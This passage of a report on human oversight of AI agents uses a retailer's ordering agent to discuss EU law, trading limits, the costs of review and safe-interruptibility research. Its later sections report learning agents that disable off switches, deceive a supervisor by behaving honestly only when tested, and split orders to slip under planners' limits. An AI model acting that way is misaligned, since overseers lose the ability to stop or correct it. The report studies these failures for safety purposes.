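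Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Where a firm relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording the article so that a firm could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

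A firm cannot avoid Article 22 just by having someone click "approve". European data protection authorities said in guidelines that the review must be more than a token gesture, and must be done by someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. When no exception applies, Article 22 therefore comes much closer than the AI Act to requiring a person's judgement in each decision.

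### Limits on trading algorithms

Long before language models, financial regulators had to deal with machines that act faster than people. EU rules that took effect in January 2018 under the MiFID II directive require firms that trade by algorithm to set limits on orders before they reach the market. Their systems must block any order whose size or price falls outside those limits and cap the number of messages sent to an exchange. After a set number of repeated trades, the system must disable the algorithm until a designated employee turns it back on.

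The firm must also have a "kill" function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds. Before staff can send an order that the limits have blocked, the risk department must verify it and a designated person must authorise it.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Market Access Rule of 2010 requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to automatically reject orders that would exceed credit or capital thresholds, fall outside price or size limits, or look like duplicates. The rule does not explicitly require a kill switch. The US futures regulator proposed requiring one in 2015 but withdrew the proposal in 2020. Knight Capital's losses in 2012 showed that written limits do not help if a firm applies them badly.

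Under rules like these, the retailer would block the order for 900 cases of ice cream on size alone. If all 40 warehouses misread the same hot week, a cap on repeated actions could halt the agent after the first few orders. Both measures work without a planner noticing the problem, but they would miss the order for 260 cases, and blocked orders lead to censored feedback. Limits are less suited to the shift agent, since a maximum quantity can't be used to detect unfair treatment of a packer. The warehouse would also still need a rota if that agent were halted, whereas a trading firm can usually stop trading for an hour.

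### Whether the overseer can oversee

The AI Act relies heavily on the people whom Article 26 requires firms to appoint. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, examined that reliance in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The paper collects cases in which someone had the formal power to intervene but rarely used it or could not use it well. It does not interpret the law.

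Between 2014 and 2019, public employment offices in Poland used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to review automated demands for repayment of welfare benefits, but management set targets that rewarded volume, and many employees processed the notices without a proper review.

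An audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have been rubber-stamping the recommendations, or the system may usually have been right. The EU's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, giving some of them recommendations from an AI designed to be fair and some from a biased one. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the biased ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

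The EDPS cases show that an overseer can be appointed and trained and still be ineffective, which is a separate problem from the errors that reviewers miss in experiments. The EDPS chose the cases to illustrate failures, so they cannot be used to estimate how often oversight fails, and most involve public bodies rather than firms with AI agents.

The EDPS, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, names four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the decision, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. The AI Act addresses the first two directly and the third by requiring that overseers have authority. The fourth depends largely on what the employer rewards. A warehouse supervisor whose bonus depends on packing speed has a financial reason not to question an agent that favours the fastest packers.

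The paper recommends giving overseers enough time, training them on real examples of the system's failures, and having outsiders audit the human reviewers as well as the software. It also describes how airport security software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. The retailer could similarly slip an invented order for 900 cases into a planner's queue occasionally, which would keep the planner alert and measure how many bad orders get through.

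The EDPS is more cautious about checking only a sample of decisions. Sampling finds mistakes after the harm has happened, and people whose cases nobody checked may have no remedy. This matters more for a packer who has lost a month of shifts than for a decision about ice cream. The EDPS recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system is unsure, and using the findings to improve the system and the training. It also warns against using oversight to justify releasing a defective system, or blaming the overseer for failures caused by too many alerts.

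### Singapore's guidance for agents

None of these laws was written with today's AI agents in mind. The main official guidance written specifically for agents comes from Singapore, whose government announced it in January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It was the first framework of its kind in the world, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026). The government updated it in May 2026, as Digital Policy Alert records. The framework is voluntary, but firms remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains.

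The framework recommends that firms assess and limit the risks before they deploy an agent, make people meaningfully accountable for it, put technical controls in place, and enable users to act responsibly. The retailer would first restrict which tools and data the purchasing agent can use, and then choose checkpoints at which a person must approve its actions. The AI Act mostly does not require such checkpoints. The framework recommends them for some actions, but the firm decides which ones.

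## Models for deciding who decides

Choosing which of an agent's actions need a person's approval is a meta-decision, meaning a decision about who or what makes a class of decisions and within what limits. At the retailer, someone has to decide that the purchasing agent may order up to three times the four-week average without approval, and someone needs the authority to change that limit.

In *The Great Power Shift*, Schrage and Kiron (2025) call this authority a meta-decision right. They argue that as AI systems generate and rank the options managers choose from, power moves from the people who make individual decisions to the people who design how the firm decides. The head of purchasing, who sets the order limits, already affects more orders than any planner does.

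Schrage and Kiron also describe a "learning-authority dilemma", in which an AI system's ability to make a decision outgrows its formal authority. At one pharmaceutical company, a system began by suggesting revenue forecasts. For a time, finance managers working with the system made the most accurate forecasts, but later the system was more accurate alone. It then gained the authority to set and adjust revenue projections. Schrage and Kiron recommend evaluating such systems and expanding their authority "when warranted", but do not say how much evidence is enough. Their article draws on interviews with executives, and Tata Consultancy Services, an IT services company, collaborated on it.

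Forecasting is an unusually easy case because the company eventually learns its real revenue whatever the forecast was, so it can keep comparing the system with its managers. The retailer, by contrast, gets only censored feedback on the orders it refuses.

### Sorting decisions by ambiguity and risk

*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), from MIT CISR, a research centre funded by member companies, offers a way to decide who makes each decision. It sorts decisions by ambiguity (how clearly the data determine the answer) and risk (how much harm a wrong answer would do and how hard it would be to reverse). Its examples come from One NZ, a New Zealand telecoms company that had more than 50 agents running in early 2026.

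| Type | Ambiguity | Risk | Example at One NZ | Who does what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Building customer lists for marketing | AI acts, and a person watches for patterns |
| Consequential | Low | High | Upgrading a customer's plan | AI acts within set limits, and people handle exceptions |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Drafting campaign ideas | People and AI shape the task together, and people judge the results |
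| Strategic | High | High | Balancing demand and capacity in the network | People define the problem and decide, and AI supplies analysis |

The matrix also covers who learns from the results. For a consequential decision, the firm names a risk owner with the authority to change the system. One NZ deploys an agent only if it has a named business owner. The chief financial officer was the owner of an agent that reconciles accounts. One NZ also tries new agents on small groups of customers first.

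One NZ's leaders also ruled that the company must never get a price wrong for a customer, and they used this rule to decide which customer interactions to automate. Taken literally, the rule would prevent both agents and employees from quoting prices, because either could make a mistake. A firm has to set an acceptable rate for such errors before it can test whether an agent is good enough.

MIT CISR based the matrix on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies, and did not compare firms that use it with firms that don't. The matrix sorts whole classes of decisions, so the retailer also needs a way to sort individual orders. Restocking ice cream is routine in most weeks, but the order for 900 cases was ambiguous and expensive.

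In computer science, a gating function is a rule that assigns each case to either a machine or a person. It is designed to minimise the total cost of the machine's errors, the person's errors and asking the person. *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to build one.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an order is wrong with probability *p*, a wrong order costs *L*, a reviewer catches a share *d* of wrong orders, and a review costs *c*. Without a review, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the retailer pays *c* and still loses *L* when the order is wrong and the reviewer misses it, so the expected cost is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. The review is cheaper when

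*p* · *d* · *L* > *c*.

If planners cost $60 an hour, a four-minute check costs $4. If a wrong order costs $400, a planner who catches 90% of wrong orders should check any order with more than a 1.1% chance of being wrong, since 4 / (0.9 × 400) = 0.011. For a planner who catches only 14%, the threshold is 7.1%.

Poor reviewers should review less, though improving them may be better. At an error rate of 5%, a review by the better planner saves $18 on average, while one by the weaker planner saves $2.80, which is less than the review costs.

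Reviewers also reject some good orders. If they reject a share *f* of them, at a cost of *G* each, review pays when *p* · *d* · *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *G*. With *f* = 2% and *G* = $100, the thresholds rise to 1.7% and 10.3%. The rule still leaves out what the retailer might learn by letting a doubtful order through.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, trace this kind of comparison to Chow's rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. They extend the rule to cases where some errors are worse than others. Their software predicts whether a river will be too warm for salmon. In their main scenario, missing a warm day counts as 100 times as bad as having to do a review, and a false alarm counts as three times as bad as a review. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction of "safe" needs review when its chance of being wrong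 exceeds 1%, while a prediction of "too warm" needs review only when that chance exceeds 33%. The retailer might similarly need different thresholds for orders that could be too large and orders that could be too small.

If planners have time for only 100 reviews a day, they should review the orders with the largest expected saving, *pdL* − *c*, rather than those most likely to be wrong. With *d* = 0.9, reviewing an order with a 2% chance of a $5,000 error saves an expected $86, while reviewing one with a 10% chance of a $100 error saves $5.

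An AI reviewer can follow this arithmetic to some extent. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model checked AI drafts in 540 separate sessions. Its instructions set each lookup at three minutes and a missed error at ten hours, so checking every line was worthwhile above an error rate of 4.5%. The model checked more as the stated error rate rose, and at 5% it checked every line in 54% of sessions. It used partial checks less than it should have, though this did little harm.

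Besides acting or asking a person, a system can also postpone a decision or gather more evidence. Kojukhov and Bovshover (2026) add a layer with these options in *Agentic AI for Cybersecurity*. When they corrupted 30% of the data, the system's accuracy stayed above 84%, while that of a fixed set of rules fell to about 61%. They used standard test data and simulated agents, so the result is little evidence of how the system would perform in a working security team. But gathering more evidence would suit the ice cream order, because fetching a weather forecast costs much less than four minutes of a planner's time.

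### Why an agent's stated confidence is not enough

The rule needs a value of *p* for each order, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the agent. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 software tasks. After an agent wrote a solution, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance that it worked. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77%, but only 22% of its solutions worked. The figures were 73% and 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

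A firm can correct for a model's consistent overconfidence by comparing its past estimates with results. For GPT-5.2 Codex, this cut the average gap between stated and actual success rates from 0.42 to 0.01. But the correction does not help the firm tell good work from bad. When one solution worked and another failed, the models' estimates ranked the working one higher only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After correction, nearly every task would get about the same probability of success, so the firm would review either almost everything or almost nothing.

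Other results are more encouraging. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence, but described the scores as useful for ranking cases. When Kaddour and colleagues told the second agent to look for bugs, the share of failed solutions rated at least 70% likely to work fell from 72% to 45%. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained small models by rewarding confidence that matched results. In text-based games, the models learned to predict earlier which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. A purchasing agent trained this way might recognize that ice cream is hard to order in summer but be unable to identify which of this week's orders is wrong.

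Newer models have replaced those that Kaddour and colleagues tested, but a firm should not assume that an upgrade solves the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that the confidence of more capable models was often no better calibrated. The retailer needs evidence from outside the agent, such as results from similar past orders.

### Adjusting authority as evidence arrives

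Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a policy that changes an agent's authority as such evidence comes in. It mixes the agent's recommendation with one from a reference process that the firm has already validated. For the retailer, this could be the old ordering formula. The delegation weight α, between 0 and 1, is the agent's share of the decision:

final order = α × agent's order + (1 − α) × reference order.

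If the agent wants 900 cases and the formula 200, a weight of 0.75 gives 725 cases and a weight of 0.25 gives 375. The policy sets the weight in five steps:

1. The firm assigns probabilities to conditions it cannot observe directly. Suppose the retailer starts the week with a 10% probability that demand is disrupted.
2. It allows for the way conditions usually change. If either condition has a 10% chance of switching each week, the probability of disruption rises to 18%.
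3. The agent reads the new data and supplies its own probabilities, a recommended order and a confidence score. Suppose it puts 80% on disruption. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, combines the two figures: (0.18 × 0.8) / (0.18 × 0.8 + 0.82 × 0.2) = 47%.
4. The software calculates "Belief-at-Risk", a measure of how dangerous it is to delegate while holding this belief.
5. It chooses α from a short list by weighing the expected gain against ordinary risk, Belief-at-Risk, distance from the reference order and the cost of intervening. It also takes account of effects on later decisions. Belief-at-Risk counts in proportion to α, so it costs nothing if the agent has no authority.

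Belief-at-Risk is *H*(1 + *D*)*C*. *H* measures uncertainty, from 0 when the firm is sure of the condition to 1 when all conditions are equally likely. *D* measures how far the belief has moved since the last decision. *C* is the expected loss. Suppose the loss is $100 in a normal week and $1,000 in a disrupted one. In a quiet week, with the probability of disruption steady at 10%, *H* is 0.47, *D* is 0 and *C* is $190, so Belief-at-Risk is about 90. After the hot week, *H* is almost 1, *D* is 0.44 and *C* is $521, so Belief-at-Risk is about 750. The policy would then tend to move the order towards the formula's 200 cases.

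If the retailer became certain of a disruption, both *H* and Belief-at-Risk would be 0, however large the expected loss. Dixon says a firm could use a different measure. Mixing works only for quantities, since a firm can't make 25% of a job offer.

Dixon proves that changing only the agent's confidence score leaves the weight unchanged. The result follows almost directly from the setup, because the proof holds everything else fixed. But an overconfident agent can still influence the policy through the probabilities it supplies in step 3.

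Dixon tested the policy on investment decisions, with 500 simulated runs for each level of AI quality. The table shows average annual growth.

| AI quality | Reference alone | AI alone | Dixon's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fails partway | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

When the AI failed partway, the average worst fall in value was 12.5% under the policy, compared with 34.8% for the AI alone. But when the AI was good, the policy gave up more than half of the extra growth that the AI offered over the reference.

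Dixon also compared the policy with five simpler ones. It scored best in three of four conditions, but the score penalised much the same things the policy was designed to avoid. On return relative to risk, it tied for first place with a simple confidence threshold. In a replay of real market data, better evidence raised the agent's weight from 0.26 to 0.76, but return relative to risk fell from 1.54 to −0.08. The tests show that the policy shifts authority as designed, but not that a firm would earn more by using it.

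### When human limits help an algorithm

A fixed limit is simpler than a changing weight. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) analyses a cap set by a person, where the firm uses either the algorithm's figure or the cap, whichever is lower. The cap can only help if it is never below the best decision; otherwise it lowers some good decisions along with the bad ones. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a minimum.

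A person's fixed cap on an algorithm's estimates becomes less useful as the algorithm gets more good data, because the algorithm's errors shrink while the cap's error stays the same. Suppose an algorithm uses past weekly sales of ice cream to estimate their average, which is stable, and sales have a standard deviation of 100 cases. With 50 weeks of data, a cap set ten cases below the true average still improves the estimate, because it removes some large overestimates. With 200 weeks of data, the same cap makes the estimate worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that with plenty of good data, fixed human limits usually bring no benefit.

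They identify three exceptions, where limits can help however much data the algorithm has:

- The algorithm lacks information about competitors. Software might recommend charging $5.10 for a gallon of petrol when the station around the corner charges $4.80. If the software has never seen that station's prices, it may have learned to charge too much. Matching the competitor's lower price then raises revenue, unless the competitor is charging far too little.
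- The algorithm uses the wrong model. If it fits a straight line to a curved relationship between price and demand, more data only make it surer of the wrong price. A manager can restrict it to prices near the one that has earned the most so far.
- The data contain systematic errors. If 10% of weekly sales records are 300 cases too high, the forecast will be 30 cases too high even after a thousand weeks.

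The order for 900 cases fits the second exception, because the agent treated a temporary jump as a lasting trend. A cap of three times the four-week average would help. A similar cap on milk, which sells steadily and has years of clean records, would probably either do nothing or block the rare large order that was right. Chen and colleagues prove their results for simple statistical models, so for language models the results are a guide to where limits are likely to help.

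### Widening and narrowing authority

An agent's record can justify more authority only if it is long enough. According to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a firm that checks *n* independent cases and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. The retailer therefore needs about 270 orders without a mistake to show that the purchasing agent's error rate is below the 1.1% threshold, which takes 15 working days at 18 random checks a day. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 orders.

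The checks must also be accurate. If planners catch only 14% of wrong orders, a true error rate of 7% will look like 1%, and the retailer will give the agent more authority because its planners are missing mistakes. The retailer should count errors from slower, more careful checks, or from how the goods sold.

The paper proposes widening authority in stages. At first the system runs without affecting anything, then people check its work, then it acts alone on a few low-risk categories, and only later on a wider but defined range. The firm chooses its threshold using one set of cases, tests it once on another, and may not relax it after seeing the errors. If the model, instructions or threshold change, the system must qualify again. The author has not tested the scheme.

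Strict requalification conflicts with learning. Every correction a planner adds to the agent's notes changes the agent, so an agent that received a new note each day would never complete its 15 days. The retailer could instead collect corrections, release them once a month and run past orders through the new version before it goes live.

A firm can reduce an agent's authority much faster than it can expand it. If one day's 18 checks found two or more bad orders, the retailer would not need to wait for more data before requiring approval for every order again, because the chance of that result would be about 1 in 6,600 if the true error rate were 0.1%.

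Someone must be responsible for setting these thresholds. In Dixon's policy, managers set the penalty on Belief-at-Risk. Raising it from 0.5 to 2.5 in the market replay cut the agent's average weight from 0.75 to 0.54. Schrage and Kiron want people and algorithms to decide together how to allocate decision rights. An agent can usefully propose a new limit, but if it could also approve one, it could grant itself authority. The retailer might let any planner tighten a limit immediately, but require both the head of purchasing and someone outside the department to approve loosening it. Outside approval matters because the purchasing department saves money when it reviews less.

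### Unknown costs, changing error rates and shared mistakes

The review rule treats costs as known. But an average loss of $400 could mean 99 mistakes that cost $200 each and one that costs $20,200. With a good reviewer, the threshold is 2.2% for the small mistakes and 0.02% for the large one, so a single threshold based on the average would be wrong for both. The cost of a review also varies, and *Queue & AI* (2026) adds the cost of making other work wait while a reviewer is busy. On a day with 300 flagged orders instead of 100, a four-minute check costs more than $4, so planners should let more low-risk orders through without review.

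Error rates change too. If 1% of unflagged orders are wrong in an average week, the retailer may reasonably leave them unchecked. In a hot week the rate for frozen goods might be 20%, yet the yearly average would barely change. Yu and colleagues tested a safeguard that sends a case to a person when its data look unlike anything in the training set. When they applied their software to ten other river stations, the safeguard flagged every case. Reviewing everything had the lowest cost at eight of the ten, but only with perfect reviewers and unlimited time, and the retailer would have neither when a thousand orders arrived at once.

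These decision models also mostly assume that errors are independent. Kaddour and colleagues found that before work began, their three AI models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Asking a second AI model may therefore add little.

Mistakes can also spread from one unreviewed action to the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by assuming that the harm from each unreviewed action grows with the share of actions left unreviewed. The best share to leave unreviewed is 78% if the initial harm is about a third of the cost of a review, and 8% if it is 80% of that cost. A rule that ignored spreading would leave every action unreviewed in both cases, because each review would cost more than the harm it prevented.

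Shared mistakes can make a single review more valuable. If agents misread the same hot week at all 40 warehouses, the retailer loses $16,000 in one morning instead of $400. But if a planner catches the mistake at one warehouse and the correction reaches the other 39 before their orders go out, that review prevents all 40 losses. The review would be worth doing even if the chance of such a mistake were only 0.03%.

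## Theory of how interventions affect learning

The review rule does not account for what the agent learns from being checked. An agent that learns from experience may learn to avoid the people who check it.

Researchers first worked out this problem for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number its designers attach to results. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person switches the robot off and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. By trying to keep the robot dry, the person has in effect changed its job, because a trip outside now earns only 0.5 on average and the robot learns to stay indoors.

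### Safe interruptibility

An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions do not change what it learns to treat as the best course of action. The formal definition uses a rule, *I*, which equals 1 when an interruption should begin (for example, because someone has pressed a button) and 0 otherwise. During an interruption, the agent follows a substitute policy, such as standing still. It obeys the rule with probability θ, so it follows the substitute policy with probability θ*I* and its own policy otherwise.

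The agent is safely interruptible if, for any rule and any substitute policy, θ can rise to 1 on some schedule that still lets the agent's own policy become, in the long run, as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions.

θ has to start below 1 because an agent that always stops at the same point never finds out what lies beyond it. This means that the agent must sometimes ignore the button. One schedule in the paper sets θ at 1 − *c*/log *t*, where *t* counts the agent's steps. With *c* = 1, the agent ignores about 14% of interruptions at step 1,000 and 7% at step one million. A smaller *c* makes the button more reliable but slows learning. A firm that needs its stop button to work every time cannot accept this condition, and then the proof no longer guarantees that the agent will learn the best policy.

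The proof for ordinary learning algorithms also requires that the number of possible situations is finite, that the agent can get from any situation to any other, and that rewards have an upper and a lower limit. The agent must try every action in every situation infinitely often, while gradually shifting towards the actions it considers best and making smaller and smaller adjustments to its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers chose the right reward.

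### Why Q-learning has the property and Sarsa does not

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of values. The entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. Suppose the agent takes action *a*, receives reward *r* and arrives in situation *s*′. Q-learning then updates the entry like this:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

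Sarsa uses almost the same rule:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. In Q-learning, "max" takes the highest value among all the actions available next. In Sarsa, *a*′ is the action that actually came next, even if a person forced it.

Suppose the best next action is worth 10, the action forced by an interruption is worth 2, and a person interrupts half the time. For simplicity, let *r* be 0 and γ be 1. Sarsa averages the values of the actions actually taken, so it learns a value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action each time, so it learns 10. If another route is unsupervised and worth 7, a Sarsa agent will switch to it, while a Q-learning agent will stay on the supervised route.

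Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa with one change. After an interruption, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the person imposed. The repaired version, Safe Sarsa, also learns 10.

However, Sarsa's 6 is the more accurate forecast, because the supervised route yields 6 on average as long as interruptions continue. Q-learning is safely interruptible because its estimate doesn't account for continuing interruptions, and this omission is a disadvantage in other settings.

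### What the agent's blindness costs

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested two larger learning systems in simple grid worlds. In one world, the agent had to cross a square where an off switch stopped it half the time, but it could first take a detour to press a button that disabled the switch. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly towards higher reward, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, did not.

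In another environment, the agent could drink whisky on its way to the goal. The whisky gave a small reward, but afterwards the agent often moved at random. Rainbow learned to drink it because Q-learning estimates the value of each square as if the agent will follow the best route from there, even when random moves will take it off that route. With Sarsa's update rule, the same system learned to avoid the whisky.

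Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following (on-policy) or a different one (off-policy). *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that this explanation is wrong, because the repaired Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores interruptions. The difference depends on the quantity that the algorithm ends up maximising.

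In their own test, the agent chose between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality. Cheating earned 1 point more than honest work in both places, and working in reality earned 2 points more than working in the simulation. Before the agent acted in reality, a supervisor ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy cheated there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent lost 3 points. Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 training runs.

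| Algorithm | Behaviour under the supervisor | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Tries to cheat in reality, and the supervisor stops it | No | Yes |
| Repaired Sarsa | Tries to cheat in reality, and the supervisor stops it | No | Yes |
| Sarsa | Chooses the simulation, where nobody supervises it, and cheats | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Behaves honestly in the simulation and cheats in reality | Yes | No |

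An evolution strategy tries many variants of a policy and keeps those that receive the most reward. It found the behaviour with the highest reward, which was to deceive the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa arguably preferable, even though these algorithms received less reward, because the supervisor can see them cheat and so learn that the reward function is faulty.

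### Several agents at once

Interrupting one agent can also affect what other agents learn. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. Because Adam does not dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind, Bob's car learns to follow too closely. Adam can then no longer brake when there is snow on the road.

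Algorithms like Q-learning still work when people intervene if an agent sees every other agent's actions, because it can tell which combination of actions led to which result. An agent that sees only its own actions cannot tell which combination was responsible. Suppose two agents each earn 1 point when they make the same choice, but people keep forcing them to make different ones. Each agent sees its choice fail but does not see that the other agent's choice was different.

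A retailer could face this problem if it had one agent for purchasing and another for pricing. When planners cut the purchasing agent's orders, products sell out. The pricing agent observes only that everything sells at the current price, so it learns to charge more.

El Mhamdi and colleagues propose sending every agent a signal whenever someone interrupts any of them, so that each agent can leave those cases out of its learning. They prove that this works if, given the situation and the action, the interruption does not depend on the result. If it does depend on the result, deleting cases can distort the data. For example, if planners step in only after a supplier has failed to deliver, and the software deletes those cases, the remaining data will include no failed deliveries by that supplier.

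### What a reduced order hides

Even an agent that ignores interruptions has to see the results of its actions to learn from them, and an override can prevent that. Suppose customers want 115 units of a product this week. Each unit sold earns $5, and each unsold unit costs $2. The agent proposes an order of 120, which would leave five units unsold and earn 115 × $5 − 5 × $2 = $565. The manager cuts the order to 100, which sells out and earns $500.

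The cut cost $65, but a manager who always cuts to 100 never sees that loss. The record shows 100 units bought, 100 sold and no waste, so the decision looks good. This is censored feedback, because the manager can see the true demand only when some stock is left over. That week, any order from 101 to 152 units would have earned more than the order of 100 did.

The manager's caution is sometimes right. If demand is only 80, an order of 120 earns $320 and an order of 100 earns $360, so the cut saves $40. Because 20 units remain unsold, the manager can work out the saving exactly. If the two kinds of week are equally common, always cutting loses $12.50 a week on average, but the manager can measure the effect of the cut only in weeks when it saved money.

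The mistake then spreads to the forecasts, because software that treats sales as demand records weeks of 80 and 100 but never 115. With these costs, the traditional ordering formula sets orders to cover demand in 5/(5 + 2), or about 71%, of weeks. It would order 115 units if given the true demand figures, but it orders 100 when given the sales records, which makes the manager seem to have been right.

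Q-learning does not solve this problem. Its guarantee of finding the best policy requires the agent to keep trying every action, and a manager who cuts every order to 100 prevents that.

### Stops and corrections

Orseau and Armstrong wanted a stop to leave the agent's values unchanged, which makes sense for a robot caught in the rain. It also makes sense when a planner halts an ice cream order because a freezer has broken down. The order may have been a good one, and the agent should place a similar one next time the freezer works. A correction, however, is meant to change the agent's values. If the planner tells the agent that the hot weather has ended, the agent should value a large order less.

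*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises another theoretical model, the off-switch game, in which an agent accepts a person's intervention only if it is unsure of its own goal and treats the person's actions as evidence about that goal. Suppose an order has a 60% chance of being worth $400 to the retailer and a 40% chance of costing it $800. Placing the order loses $80 on average. Asking a planner who knows which outcome it will have gains $240 on average, because the planner will release only good orders. An agent certain that the order was worth $400 would expect to gain nothing by asking.

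The two theories interpret refusals differently because they assume different reasons for them. In the off-switch game, the person refuses because the action is bad. In the robot example, the reason has nothing to do with the value of carrying boxes. A retailer's planners refuse orders for both kinds of reason, and the software can tell which kind applies only if the planner gives the reason. Treating every refusal as a correction would teach the agent that large orders are bad when planners refused them only because freezers were broken, while treating every refusal as a stop would ignore the planners' judgement about which orders are bad.

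Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers an agent that regards its goal as settled and sees no value in human correction. To such an agent, a person's power to override it is only a risk to the goal, whatever the goal is. Even an agent that wants people to do well could benefit from making overrides less likely, since it can often do this without harming anyone. For example, a purchasing agent might write increasingly persuasive justifications for its orders. Clark acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common such agents are. The argument does not apply to agents that are unsure of their goals.

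Designers can instead write a goal that avoids the problem. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proves that a designer can turn any goal of a basic type into one under which the agent accepts both interruptions and changes to its goal. But the agent still has to adopt that goal, and a firm that rents its model has little control over whether it does.

### How far the theorems reach language models

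The theorems cover very little of what happens in an agent built on a language model. Most such agents have frozen weights, so a planner's refusal does not change the model. The agent also has no table of values that an update rule could protect.

The agent's notes can still change. Suppose it writes, "Planners refuse orders above €10,000, so keep each order below that." Much like Sarsa's update, this note makes the planners' behaviour part of the task, and it could lead the agent to split its orders. No theorem limits what an agent may write in its notes. But the firm can read them and delete that line, which it cannot do with a belief stored in the weights.

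If a firm does train the weights, the training method can affect whether the model learns to resist intervention. Most reinforcement learning on language models uses policy-gradient methods, which include A2C. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible, and A2C learned to disable its off switch. A firm that rewards a model for profitable orders should therefore assume that the model could learn to avoid its planners.

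Training a model to imitate approved orders carries a different risk. The model has no reward to gain by avoiding interruptions, but it learns to copy the planners' overrides. If the approved orders are always for 100, the model will propose 100, and planners will no longer need to cut its orders. The firm might take this as a sign that the agent has improved.

Research on interrupting language models mostly concerns the current task. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) measures how well agents continue a web task after the user changes the request. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) examines interruptions to a model's reasoning but leaves training models to handle them for future work. Neither paper measures whether interrupting an agent changes how it behaves on later tasks.

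### Recording the proposal, the override and the reason

The simplest remedy is to record the agent's proposal with the person's decision and a short reason for it. For the order above, the record would show a proposal of 120, a final order of 100 and a reason such as "expecting rain". The retailer can then count how often it rained when that reason was given. According to *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026), people who run language-model agents today discard such interventions or, at best, replay them as training data.

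The record must also show which action took place. Suppose an agent proposes an order of 900, planners cut it to 200, and the log links the resulting profit to the 900. An agent that learns from this log will credit its own proposal with the planners' result. Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow's software so that it learned from the action that took place instead of the one the agent had chosen. Rainbow ignored the off switch only because of this change.

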